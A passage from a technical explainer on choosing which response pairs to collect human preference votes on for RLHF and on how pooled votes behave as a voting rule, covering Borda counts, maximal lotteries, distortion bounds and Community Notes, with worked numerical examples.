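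Suppose an ensemble of 100 heads scores two pairs of completions. In the first pair, the completions are nearly identical, and every head gives each one a 50% chance of being preferred. The second pair is a joke and a plain answer. Half the heads give the joke a 90% chance and half give it 10%, so the average is again 50%.

The expected information from a vote is the uncertainty of the average prediction minus the average uncertainty of the heads:

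$$I=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k),\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Here p_k is the prediction of head k, K is the number of heads and p̄ is the average prediction. H is the entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. For the near-copies, I = 1 − 1 = 0. The vote is unpredictable, but we would learn nothing about the scores from it. For the joke and the plain answer, each head is fairly confident, with an entropy of 0.47 bits, so I ≈ 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

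If the user picks the joke, the heads that predicted 90% get nine times the weight of the others, which raises the combined prediction from 50% to 82%. A second vote on the same pair would yield only about 0.21 bits of information, so the program should soon move on to another question.

### Sixteen completions and a hundred heads

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) built this idea into the whole training process. Their policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with no previous preference training. The reward model started from the same network, and its 100 extra heads increased the parameter count by less than 5%.

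Each head adds the outputs of two small networks, one that keeps its random starting weights and one that learns from votes. For kinds of text with many votes, the trained network learns to correct for the random one, and the heads come to agree. Their predictions still differ for kinds of text with no votes, because the random networks differ. For example, if two texts would otherwise score equally, but the random network puts the first 1.5 ahead in one head and 1.5 behind in another, those heads will predict an 82% and an 18% chance that a user prefers the first text.

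Training then repeats the same steps:

1. The policy writes 16 completions to a prompt, drawing each token from the five most likely ones.
2. Each head predicts the winner of all 120 pairs, which gives 12,000 predictions.
3. The program selects the pair whose predictions have the largest variance across the heads, and asks for a vote on it.
4. After 64 prompts, the program updates the reward model, the heads and the policy. The new policy then writes completions to the next 64 prompts.

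The variance is 0 for the near-copies in the example and 0.16 for the joke and the plain answer. Variance is a convenient but imperfect substitute for information. It is the same whether heads split between 99% and 79% or between 60% and 40%, yet a vote would yield about 0.09 bits in the first case and 0.03 in the second.

One prompt asked for the sentiment of a comment about getting water from vegetables. The program selected the pair "positive" and "Neutral", while the pair with the smallest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

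#### The nudge that prevents collapse

The policy learns from the reward model's prediction for a pair. The strength of the push on completion Y, compared with completion Y′, is

$$p(Y\succ Y')-\tfrac12+\varepsilon$$

where p is the predicted chance that Y wins and ε is a small positive number, which Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge. If Y has a 70% chance and ε is 0.02, the push is +0.22 for Y and −0.18 for Y′. Without the nudge, it would be +0.20 and −0.20.

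In their experiments, earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. A lower learning rate delayed the collapse but reduced performance, whereas the nudge prevented it without reducing performance. They give no theory for this result. A likely reason is that lowering the loser's probability frees probability for texts that nobody has sampled, and the nudge keeps more of that probability on texts the policy already writes.

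The policy also trains on pairs without votes. For each prompt in the batch, the program adds a pair made up of the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 completions, then does the same for another 64 prompts that get no votes. One vote can therefore influence many updates. The team also tried training the policy directly on votes, but those versions were not competitive.

#### The four-way comparison

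| Method | Completions that receive votes | When the models change |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Random pairs from the starting model | Once, after all the votes |
| Periodic | Random pairs from the latest policy | Every 25,600 votes, training from scratch each time |
| Online | Random pairs from the current policy | Every 64 votes |
| Information-directed | The most disputed of 120 pairs from the current policy | Every 64 votes |

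The test measured how often each trained policy beat the starting model on 1,000 new prompts. All three alternatives did much better than offline training, and the information-directed method did best. It needed fewer than 20,000 choices (about 310 updates) to match offline training on 200,000 choices.

That tenfold gain comes from frequent updates, the nudge and the choice of pairs together, so it overstates the effect of the choice of pairs alone. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier work on active exploration achieved twofold to fivefold gains on a narrower range of prompts.

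All the votes were simulated. A reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on real human feedback, scored both completions, and the program then drew a winner using the Bradley–Terry formula. The simulated votes therefore followed exactly the formula that the learner assumed, and reflected a single set of preferences rather than those of many people. The same simulator also graded the final policies, so a policy that exploited its flaws would have looked better than it was. The result may not carry over to policies much larger than 9 billion parameters, and the researchers say they do not give enough detail to reproduce the work.

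They also project a thousandfold gain, with 1 million choices matching a billion offline. This extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the 200,000 choices in the experiment. They fitted a curve of the form

$$w(n)=1-0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

where w is the win rate after n choices, and a and b differ between methods. For the gain to grow from 10 at 20,000 choices to 1,000 at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed method as for offline training. If the ratio were 1.9, the projected gain would be about 340. The tenfold result is much better evidence than the projection.

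### Near-ties

A developer can also aim to learn which text is better in as many pairs as possible. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that the program should then select the pair whose margin of error most exceeds its estimated score gap. Here are three pairs with invented numbers:

| Pair | Estimated gap | Margin of error | Margin minus gap |
|---|---|---|---|
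| Two recipes | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Two emails | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Two poems | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

A program that picked the largest margin of error would choose the recipes, even though the gap is almost certainly between 0.5 and 3.5 and the better recipe is already clear. If it picked the smallest gap, it would choose the poems, even though there is little left to learn about them. Zhao and Jun's rule chooses the emails. DeepMind's variance rule would probably rate the recipes and emails about equally, because the range of likely win probabilities is about as wide for the recipes (62–97%) as for the emails (38–75%).

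Zhao and Jun's rule can save many votes when a few pairs are much harder than the rest. Suppose there are 100 unrelated pairs, 99 with a gap of 1 and one with a gap of 0.1. If the program keeps all the margins of error similar, the number of votes it needs is proportional to 100/0.1², or 10,000. Under Zhao and Jun's rule, the number is proportional to 100 + 1/0.1², or 200. These formulas leave out constants, so they give only the rough size of the saving, not the number of votes.

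Zhao and Jun tested the rule on human votes from HH-RLHF. They fitted a linear score to fixed embeddings and selected 50 pairs at a time. Averaged over 50 runs, the scores fitted using their rule predicted held-out votes better than those fitted using five alternatives. When they used the fitted scores to pick the best of eight new completions, their method's picks also scored higher on two other reward models, though some differences were within the margin of error.

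Choosing pairs only by the smallest gap improved results slowly at first on HH-RLHF, and did far worse than every alternative on a set of artificial pairs. The hardest of those artificial pairs all differed in the same feature, so the program kept selecting pairs that differed in that feature and learned little about the others.

Near-ties take many votes to settle and may matter little to users. If people prefer one text 55% of the time, it takes about 380 votes on that pair to distinguish the preference from a coin toss with 95% confidence. At 80%, it takes about seven. Zhao and Jun's measure counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, even though a user loses almost nothing by getting the slightly worse of two nearly equal poems.

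### Large gaps

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) had 30 open-weight models answer each prompt and compared nine rules for selecting two of the answers, using an LLM judge in place of users. It found that pairs with a large expected gap in quality were better for training a policy.

DeltaUCB, a new selection rule, selects the two answers whose scores could plausibly differ the most. Suppose answer A has an estimated score of 1.0 ± 0.5, B has −0.5 ± 0.3 and C has −0.2 ± 1.0. The gap between A and B could be as large as 1.5 + 0.8 = 2.3, and the gap between A and C could be as large as 1.5 + 1.2 = 2.7. DeltaUCB therefore selects A and C, even though B has the lowest estimate. Another new rule, DRTS, draws plausible scores at random and pairs the highest-scoring answer in one draw with the lowest-scoring answer in another.

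For each rule, they used the votes to train a policy with DPO and a separate reward model. The table shows the gains over the starting model in percentage points, with the policy's gain averaged over four benchmarks.

| Rule | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Greatest uncertainty | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers likely to be the best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Large gap (DRTS) | 12.7 | 31.2 |
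| Large gap (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Qwen 3 32B always beats Qwen 3 0.6B | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences as noise if they are below 0.8 points for policies or 2 points for reward models, so the greatest-uncertainty rule is not clearly better than choosing pairs at random, even for reward models. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the large-gap rules beat policies trained on 60,000 random pairs.

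The last row of the table makes this result less relevant to user feedback. The method in that row always counted the larger Qwen model's answer as the winner, so it needed no votes, and it produced the best policy. A policy can evidently score well on these benchmarks by learning to write more like a strong model and less like a weak one, without learning anything about what users prefer. More than half of DRTS's lead over random pairs also came from AlpacaEval 2, which uses an LLM judge. The reward-model results are better evidence that the choice of pairs helped, because the fixed Qwen pairing did badly there.

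### When random pairs are good enough

Large score gaps are harder to find when all the completions come from one policy. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that first selects the prompts on which the policy's completions are most unpredictable, then picks the pairs of completions with the largest gap between their DPO-implied scores. The paper compared this method with choosing pairs at random on four models of up to 7 billion parameters, using several reward models and language models as judges.

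Active selection did not consistently improve win rate over random selection, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. But when Gemma-2B was trained to give harmless answers using one of the judges, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points with random selection and hardly changed with active selection. The standard deviation across the random runs was 15.9 points, which suggests that a few runs with very large drops caused most of the average loss.

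Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern model's own completions already vary enough for random pairs to teach it well. Their selection rule may also be part of the problem, because unpredictable text is a poor guide to uncertain preferences. Completions of a story request will be unpredictable even if a reward model accurately predicts which ones people like. Razin and colleagues' experiments also showed that DPO's implied scores often transfer badly to differently worded texts. The DeepMind method used a separate reward model and measured its uncertainty with an ensemble. Since neither Oh and colleagues nor the DeepMind team tested the other's rule, we can't tell how much of the difference in their results comes from the choice of rule.

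### Adding a bonus for unfamiliar texts

A selection rule can choose only from the completions the policy generates. If the policy generates a particularly good kind of answer once in 1,000 attempts, a set of 16 completions will include one only 1.6% of the time. An exploration bonus changes the policy's training so that unfamiliar texts remain likely enough to appear and receive votes.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give each pair a bonus

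$$b=\gamma\sqrt{\psi^{\top}V^{-1}\psi}$$

where ψ is the difference between the two embeddings, V is a table that records the differences in past votes, and γ sets the size of the bonus. In a simple case, a difference of length 1 in a direction without any votes gets a bonus of γ. After 99 votes on differences of the same size in that direction, the bonus falls to γ/√100, or 0.1γ.

Their method, DEPO, adds the following term to the DPO objective for each sampled completion:

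$$\alpha\,\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}+b\right)$$

The weight α sets how strongly this term affects training. Suppose early votes have lowered a completion's implied score, the part of the formula that begins with β, to −2. The term's upward push on the completion's probability is then proportional to 0.10 without a bonus and 0.25 with a bonus of 2. For a completion still at its starting probability, the same bonus would reduce this factor from 0.25 to 0.10. The formula therefore mainly helps unfamiliar completions that the policy has already become less likely to produce.

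After three rounds of training on votes from a reward model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 41.6% on AlpacaEval 2 with DEPO, 36.1% with DPO alone and 40.1% with the best competing bonus. The gains were smaller when the reward model that supplied the votes also graded the answers. On general prompts, the win rate was 92.8% with DEPO and 91.2% with DPO alone. Doubling α reduced it to 89.6%, so a bonus that is too large can be worse than none. In a programming test where the votes came from running the code, DEPO solved 18.8% of the medium problems and DPO solved 14.5%, so the benefit doesn't depend entirely on how a reward model scores answers.

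The exploration bonus probably didn't cause the temporary drop on the science benchmark GPQA, although Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to exploration. DPO without a bonus dropped the most, by about 2.1 points, compared with 0.6 for DEPO.

The best rule depends on what the developer wants to train. Zhao and Jun's rule is a good choice for a reward model that must order a fixed collection of completions, and it has some support from human votes. Pairs with large gaps are best for building a DPO dataset from models of very different strength. Choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement suits a policy that keeps learning through a reward model, and a bonus is worth trying if good completions rarely appear among the samples. A developer without an ensemble or a varied set of models should start with random pairs.

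### What exploration costs users

All of these experiments used stored votes or automatic judges, so they don't show how customers would react. In a live product, an informative pair may contain an answer that the company would never otherwise have shown. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) measures this loss in quality as regret, which is how far the average score of the two answers falls below that of the best possible policy. If that policy would score 1.0, showing answers worth 0.9 and 0.2 gives a regret of (0.1 + 0.8)/2, or 0.45, while showing answers worth 0.9 and 0.8 gives 0.15.

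A user who can tell which answer is better can keep that one, so the average may overstate the harm. But someone asking about a medicine may follow the worse answer. The large-gap rules are particularly risky because they pair a strong answer with a weak one by design. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues offer one version of their algorithm that limits regret during learning, which is better suited to customers. Another version explores freely and aims only for a good final policy, so it is better suited to paid testers.

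Showing two answers also interrupts people who wanted one. If one user in five votes, a company must show 100,000 pairs to collect 20,000 votes. Extra completions take computing time too. Generating 16 completions for 2% of prompts, and one for the rest, increases the number of completions by 30%. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues reduce the burden by selecting informative pairs in batches, so many people can answer at once and training doesn't have to stop for each vote.

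Finally, the votes depend on the rule that selected the pairs, and this can change the fitted scores. In the earlier example, no three scores could match the results for texts A, B and C. With ten votes on each pair, the best fit put A 0.99 above C and B 0.28 above C. If an active rule had collected 100 votes on A and C, with the same 60% preferring A, those gaps would shrink to about 0.49 and 0.04. B would then look hardly better than C, even though the users' preferences were the same, because the pair with the most votes has the most influence on the fit.

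Even when the model is right, adaptive selection can invalidate the usual margins of error. The theoretical version of Zhao and Jun's method therefore collects fresh votes on the selected pairs before the final fit, which roughly doubles the number of votes needed at that stage. A precaution that requires fewer votes is to choose some pairs at random and keep their votes for testing. If 2,000 of 20,000 votes come from random pairs, the developer can estimate the reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs to within about two percentage points.

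## Pooling feedback from users who disagree

When users disagree, giving each text a single score amounts to holding an election, with the loss function as the voting rule. The Bradley–Terry loss applies the Borda count, an eighteenth-century rule that favours compromises and can produce a different winner when a losing option is added.

### What a pooled total leaves out

Vote totals can't distinguish users who have no firm preference from groups of users with opposite preferences. A 50–50 split between a blunt answer and a gentle one may mean that nobody cares which they get, or that half the users badly want bluntness and the other half strongly dislike it.

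Halpern and colleagues describe research in which a second vote from each person is enough to tell such populations apart, under fairly mild assumptions. If everyone judges two similar pairs, indifferent people will choose the blunt answer both times or the gentle answer both times in about half of cases, and people with firm tastes will do so almost always. Asking for the best of three answers can also reveal more, and so can the time a person takes to decide. (With many votes from each person, a company can go further and fit separate scores for each user.)

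Pooling also hides how much an answer matters to the people who want it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Here is the example with invented values between 0 and 1:

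| Answer | Worth to the 80% who are well off | Worth to the 20% on low incomes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the grant | 0 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Leaves it out | 0.05 | 0 | 0.04 |

The answer that mentions the grant is worth more than four times as much on average as the one that doesn't, but it loses by 80% to 20% if everyone votes for the answer they prefer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always use pooled votes to rank answers correctly by average value, even with unlimited votes.

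### Why a fitted score is a Borda count

The Borda count, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, ranks options by how often they beat the others across all voters. For a text y it is the chance that a random voter prefers y to a randomly drawn alternative z:

$$B(y)=\mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y\succ z)\big]$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry scores fitted to pooled votes put texts in exactly this order, provided that votes are unlimited and every text has its own free score. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, a small change in any text's score s_y no longer reduces the loss, so the slope of the loss with respect to s_y is zero. Working out that slope gives

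$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(s_y-s_z)\big]=\mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y\succ z)\big]=B(y)$$

The left side is the average win rate that the scores predict for y. The equation is the known result that the best fit reproduces each text's total wins. The left side is the same function of s_y for every text, because all texts face the same alternatives, and it always rises with s_y. A text therefore has a higher score than another if and only if it has a higher Borda count.

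*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the consequences with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last.

| Pair | Votes |
|---|---|
| Blue against red | 3–2 |
| Blue against green | 3–2 |
| Red against green | 5–0 |

Red has 7 wins in total, blue 6 and green 2. The best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. They imply a 58% chance that red beats blue, although three people in five prefer blue.

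Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that blue should win because a majority rank it first. But red is nobody's last choice, and the rankings don't show which colour would make the group happier. Red would be better if the three blue voters like it nearly as much as blue and the other two hate blue, but blue would be better if its voters dislike red and the other two would be almost as happy with blue. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as rewarding broad acceptance, and note the usual criticism that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

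Another result from Siththaranjan and colleagues explains the blind spot in the Pell Grant example. A text's Borda count equals its average percentile in the voters' own rankings, so moving up ten percentiles counts the same whether it saves a reader a minute or secures her a college place. Borda count still ranks texts by their average worth if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every text. That may be roughly true of small differences in phrasing, but it isn't true of the grant, which matters enormously to some users and hardly at all to the rest.

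A Borda count also gives people a reason to vote dishonestly. If two of the three blue voters claim to prefer green to red, red falls from 7 wins to 5 and blue wins with 6. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies rules under which nobody gains by lying. One rule picks a voter at random and follows that person's preferences. Another reduces each person's preferences to a yes or no on every question the model will face and holds a separate vote on each, so nobody gains by exaggerating. Both rules discard the strength of people's preferences, even when people report it honestly. The paper also cites Median-of-MLEs, a method that approximately removes the incentive to lie when the system learns from noisy votes. An ordinary user who votes once a month has little reason to vote strategically, so the realistic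 threat is an organised group.

### How the alternatives change the winner

When the only options are blue and red, blue wins by three votes to two. Adding green doesn't change anyone's preference between blue and red, but all five voters prefer red to green, and these five extra wins put red in first place.

The result also depends on how often each alternative appears. If green makes up a share g of the texts that the program draws for comparison, red's Borda count minus blue's is

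$$-0.1(1-g)+0.4g$$

A text drawn against itself counts as a tie. Red moves ahead once green makes up more than a fifth of the texts, and that share depends on what the language model happens to write. If the model tends to produce green answers in many wordings, those near-copies can determine whether red or blue ranks higher. Rules that choose informative pairs also change the mix of texts being compared.

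Halpern and colleagues report a correction that weights each text by how much of the space of possible texts lies nearest to it. Eight near-copies of green then share roughly the weight of one green answer, and adding a ninth hardly changes any score. But the weights depend on the embedding. In the colour example, an embedding that gives the three colours equal weight still leads to red, while one that puts green in a small part of the space may lead to blue.

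#### When texts share features

In practice, a reward model can't score every text independently, so it may contradict even a unanimous vote. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) proves that a reward computed as a weighted sum of features can rank two texts in the opposite order from every voter. Such a reward can also contradict majorities when all pairs receive the same number of comparisons.

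In a small example, two-thirds of users always choose the more detailed answer, and one-third always choose the warmer one. They vote equally often on three pairs of answers, each from a different prompt.

| Pair | Extra detail in A | Extra warmth in A | Users who choose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −3 | 67% |
| 2 | 5 | −1 | 67% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100% |

The best-fitting weights are about +0.12 for detail and −0.16 for warmth, so in the third pair A scores 0.004 less than B, although everyone prefers A. The weight on warmth is negative even though no user dislikes warmth, because in the first two pairs the warmer answer was also less detailed and lost. The answers in the third pair differ too little to correct this. Real reward models can adjust their features during training, but Halpern and colleagues cite later work that finds the same failure in richer models.

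### When one person judges each pair

Developers often collect a single vote on each pair. Dong and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Xiao and others that, in this case, the usual procedure does respect pairwise majorities and gives the top score to a text that beats all the others.

The second part follows from counting wins. Among n texts, one that wins every pairing has n − 1 wins. Each of the others lost at least once, so none has more than n − 2, and the text with the most wins gets the highest score. When the votes contain no contradictions, counting wins also puts all the texts in the order the votes imply.

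But here each pair has only one voter, whose vote counts as the majority. If we draw a random member of the colour group for each of the three pairs, red wins both its pairings 40% of the time and blue wins both 36% of the time. In the other 24% of cases, each colour wins once and all three tie. The scores are always consistent with the votes in the data, yet blue, which a majority of the group prefers, comes first only about a third of the time.

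The guarantee also applies to separate scores for each text, but a reward model treats similar texts alike. Single votes on thousands of similar pairs will therefore act as a pooled vote and produce the Borda count again, so Xiao's result gives only weak support for pooling in a large product.

A more direct way to respect majorities is to collect several votes on each pair and keep only the winner. Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent systems do this before fitting the scores. In the colour example, blue then has two wins, red one and green none. This method needs more votes, and it treats a 51% majority the same as a unanimous one.

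### Randomising between answers

Sometimes no text beats all the others by majority vote. Suppose three people rank three texts, called red, blue and green. Ana ranks them red, blue, green, Bob ranks them green, red, blue, and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. Red beats blue by two votes to one, blue beats green, and green beats red. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a loop, which voting theorists call a Condorcet cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that such a cycle must exist whenever no text beats all the others. Majorities can contradict each other in this way even within one text if people judge its parts separately.

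No set of scores can represent a cycle. In an example from Dong and colleagues, every winner gets two-thirds of the votes, so each win requires a score gap of 0.69, and the three gaps around the cycle would have to add up to 2.08. For any three scores, however, they add up to 0. The best fit gives all three texts the same score, and chance effects in training will then determine which one the policy is most likely to produce.

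Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose maximal lotteries instead. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities for the available texts such that no other text, or mixture of texts, would beat it on average. Define the margin between two texts as the share of voters who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the second. The lottery p must satisfy

$$\sum_{y,z}p(y)\,q(z)\,\big[P(y\succ z)-P(z\succ y)\big]\ge 0\quad\text{for every alternative lottery } q$$

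For Ana, Bob and Carla, each colour gets a probability of one third. Suppose instead that red beats blue with 60% of the votes, blue beats green with 70% and green beats red with 80%, giving margins of 20, 40 and 60 points. In a three-way cycle, each text's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so red gets 40/120, blue 60/120 and green 20/120. A rival that always offers red gains 20 points against blue half the time and loses 60 points against green a sixth of the time, so its average margin is zero.

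A developer can't list every possible text and solve for the probabilities, but Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy towards the same solution. A model predicts which of two completions people will prefer, and the policy improves by competing with versions of itself, usually with a KL penalty on both sides. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove the link between Nash learning and maximal lotteries, and report that Nash learning handled majorities, cycles and irrelevant alternatives better than the usual procedure in controlled experiments.

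The lottery avoids the problem with green, since it always chooses blue whether or not green is an option. Adding exact copies of a text doesn't affect it either, though Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies still can. However, the lottery doesn't score completions, so a team can't use it to say how good one completion is. Users who ask the same question may also get different answers.

A maximal lottery can leave minorities with no share of the answers, because if 51% of users prefer one answer to every other, the lottery will show that answer every time. In the example where 80% of votes are against mentioning the Pell Grant, the lottery would never show an answer that mentions the grant. To give minorities a share, a developer could follow a randomly chosen voter, which would produce red 40% of the time in the colour example. Halpern and colleagues also describe fitting a few reward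 models whose combined choices match the observed vote shares, then sampling among the resulting policies.

### How much welfare pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how far a policy trained on pooled votes can fall short of the best one. They give each user a value between 0 and 1 for every text and define

$$\text{distortion}=\frac{\text{best achievable average value}}{\text{average value that the method achieves}}$$

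A method's distortion is the worst such ratio over all possible populations. A ratio of 1 would be perfect. In the Pell Grant example, a method that leaves out the grant achieves 0.04 where 0.18 was possible, a ratio of 4.5.

The bounds depend on how decisively people vote. Suppose a user whose values for two texts differ by Δ chooses the better one with probability σ(κΔ). With κ = 5, a difference of 0.2 gives 73% and the maximum difference of 1 gives 99%. (Gölz and colleagues write β for κ, but it has nothing to do with the weight of the KL penalty.)

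Indecision is useful because it reveals how strong a preference is. With κ = 5, well-off students in the Pell Grant example would choose the answer without the grant only 56% of the time, since they hardly care, while low-income students would choose the answer with the grant 99% of the time. The answer with the grant would win the pooled vote with 55%. With κ = 50, the well-off students would follow their slight preference much more consistently, and the answer with the grant would get only 26%.

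| Method | Distortion if the policy may drift freely | Distortion if it must stay near the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled score (RLHF or DPO) | At least about κ and at most a multiple of κ² | Can grow exponentially with κ, or have no limit that depends on κ |
| Nash learning | About κ/2 | About κ/2 |
| Any method, with one vote per user | At least about κ/2 | At least about κ/2 |

The approximations hold for large κ. At κ = 5, the exact lower limit for any method is about 2.5, so for some populations even the best method achieves only about two-fifths of the possible average value. In theory, no method can get closer to the limit than Nash learning does.

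The exponential result was alarming because almost every developer keeps the policy near the starting model. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traced the result to a mismatch between the texts people vote on and the texts the starting model writes. In the colour example, if green is common in the vote data but the starting model almost never writes it, comparisons with green will decide whether the policy prefers red or blue, even though users will hardly ever see green.

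They analyse a version of RLHF that caps extreme scores. In a representative case, its distortion is proportional to κB, apart from smaller factors. B is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a text's probability in the vote data and its probability under the starting model. B is about 3 if no text is more than 20 times as likely in one as in the other, and about 7 if the limit is 1,000 times. When the vote data and the starting model have the same distribution, distortion is at most a constant multiple of κ, which is the best possible rate of growth.

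The reply by Oko and colleagues, which shares an author (Nika Haghtalab) with the earlier paper, changes the practical conclusion without overturning the earlier bounds. They call RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner" in the subtitle, and describe the loss in their plain-language summary as moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. A developer can limit the mismatch by collecting votes on the starting model's own completions. Datasets that mix answers from dozens of models are riskier. Rules that deliberately pair a strong answer with a weak one are also riskier, because Gölz and colleagues' unlimited distortion arises when the choice of one text in a pair depends on the other.

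Both papers prove worst-case results for a single prompt and assume that each user votes according to their own Bradley–Terry model. Neither bound predicts the loss in a typical product. Predicting it would require measuring how much real users value different answers, which can't be done from votes alone.

### Protecting the worst-off group

A policy can have a good average and still serve one group badly. If the developer knows which group each vote came from, it can fit a score for each group and choose the policy whose lowest group average is as high as possible:

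$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_g(x,y)\big]$$

Here r_g is the score for group g. Suppose a majority makes up 80% of users and scores three answers at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, while the minority scores them at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5. The averages across all users are 0.74, 0.68 and 0.50, so a developer maximising the average would show the first answer. A developer using the worst-group rule would show the second, which raises the minority's score from 0.1 to 0.6 and lowers the average by 0.06.

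The loss in average welfare can be far larger. Suppose 1% of users dislike everything and value two answers at 0.20 and 0.21, while the other 99% value them at 0.9 and 0.3. The worst-group rule picks the second answer, which gives the 1% an extra 0.01 but cuts the average from 0.89 to 0.30. Wojtowicz and colleagues offer a more flexible version, which maximises average welfare while guaranteeing every person or group a minimum level of welfare. Setting that minimum as high as possible gives the worst-group rule.

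*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* sets a weaker requirement. Its method searches for Pareto-optimal policies, under which no group could do better without another doing worse. This rules out the third answer in the first example, because both groups prefer the second, but it doesn't settle the choice between the first and second.

Optimising for the worst-off group requires comparing scores between groups, and votes don't provide a common scale. The zero point of each group's Bradley–Terry scores is arbitrary, so the lowest score doesn't identify the worst-off group. Wojtowicz and colleagues set the zero by measuring each person's gain over a model that chooses at random between the two options. The units remain a problem, since a group that votes carelessly will appear to care less about everything. Small groups also supply few votes, so the method may favour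 whichever group looks worst off by chance. The developer has to define the groups, which determines who gets protection.

### Modelling the spread of scores

Often the developer doesn't know who voted or why. Siththaranjan and colleagues use *hidden context* for anything that affects a vote but doesn't reach the reward model, such as the voter's income or the instructions she followed. Their method gives each text a range of possible scores instead of one. In the simpler version, the model returns a mean m and a standard deviation v for each text, and the loss for a vote in which y⁺ beat y⁻ is

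$$L=-\log\Phi\left(\frac{m^+-m^-}{\sqrt{(v^+)^2+(v^-)^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a controversial answer has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 2.0, and a safe one has 1.5 and 0.3, the controversial answer should win 60% of votes. A cautious developer can compare their first percentiles instead, the scores that each exceeds 99% of the time. These are about −2.7 and +0.8, so the safe answer is well ahead.

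The model still can't infer the spread from a single 50–50 pair, because equal means give Φ(0) = 50% whatever the standard deviations are. It has to use results against many other texts. A polarising text loses to weak texts and beats strong ones more often than its mean would suggest.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some labellers chose the more helpful reply and others chose the less harmful one. They trained a reward model on both kinds of judgement without marking which was which. They then measured how often it scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a model's safeguards.

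| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| One score, helpfulness votes | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score, harmlessness votes | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score, both kinds of vote | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, judged by first percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Probabilities for a set of score levels | 32.1% | 66.2% |
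| The same, judged by first percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Modelling the spread made the reward model slightly more vulnerable, but the cautious choice more than made up for it. The method also detected mixed data well. The text itself explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness votes and 77% for the harmlessness votes, but only 53% when the two were combined.

The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is unusually clear-cut, and disagreements among ordinary users are messier. A wide spread of scores could mean that people disagree on principle or just that they find a text hard to judge. Caution is also the wrong response to some disagreements. Scores for information about the Pell Grant would vary widely, because it is valuable to some students and useless to others, and a policy trained on first-percentile scores would learn to leave it out.

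### Requiring approval from people who usually disagree

Community Notes, the system X uses to decide which user-written notes appear under misleading posts, looks for approval from people who normally disagree. It starts from the same formula as the basic model of star ratings and adds one term:

$$\text{rating}=\mu+b_u+q_y+f_u\,g_y+\text{noise}$$

As before, μ is the average rating, b_u is user u's tendency to rate high or low, and q_y is the quality of text y. The new term multiplies the user's viewpoint f_u by the text's slant g_y. The program finds the values that best explain who approved of what, so users don't have to declare their viewpoints. It penalizes large values of q_y more heavily than large values of the viewpoint term, so a note gets little credit for quality if shared viewpoints can explain its approval. X shows notes whose q_y is high enough.

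Suppose 90 users have a viewpoint of +1 and 10 have −1. Text A has 90% approval in the first camp and 10% in the second, while text B has 70% in both. Pooled approval is 82% for A and 70% for B, so A would win an ordinary count. With μ = 0.5, no differences in b_u and no penalties, the formula gives A a slant of 0.4 and a quality of 0, since its approval averages 50% across the camps. B gets a slant of 0 and a quality of 0.2, so it wins. The size of each camp no longer affects the result, which makes it harder for a large group to get its favourites chosen by numbers alone.

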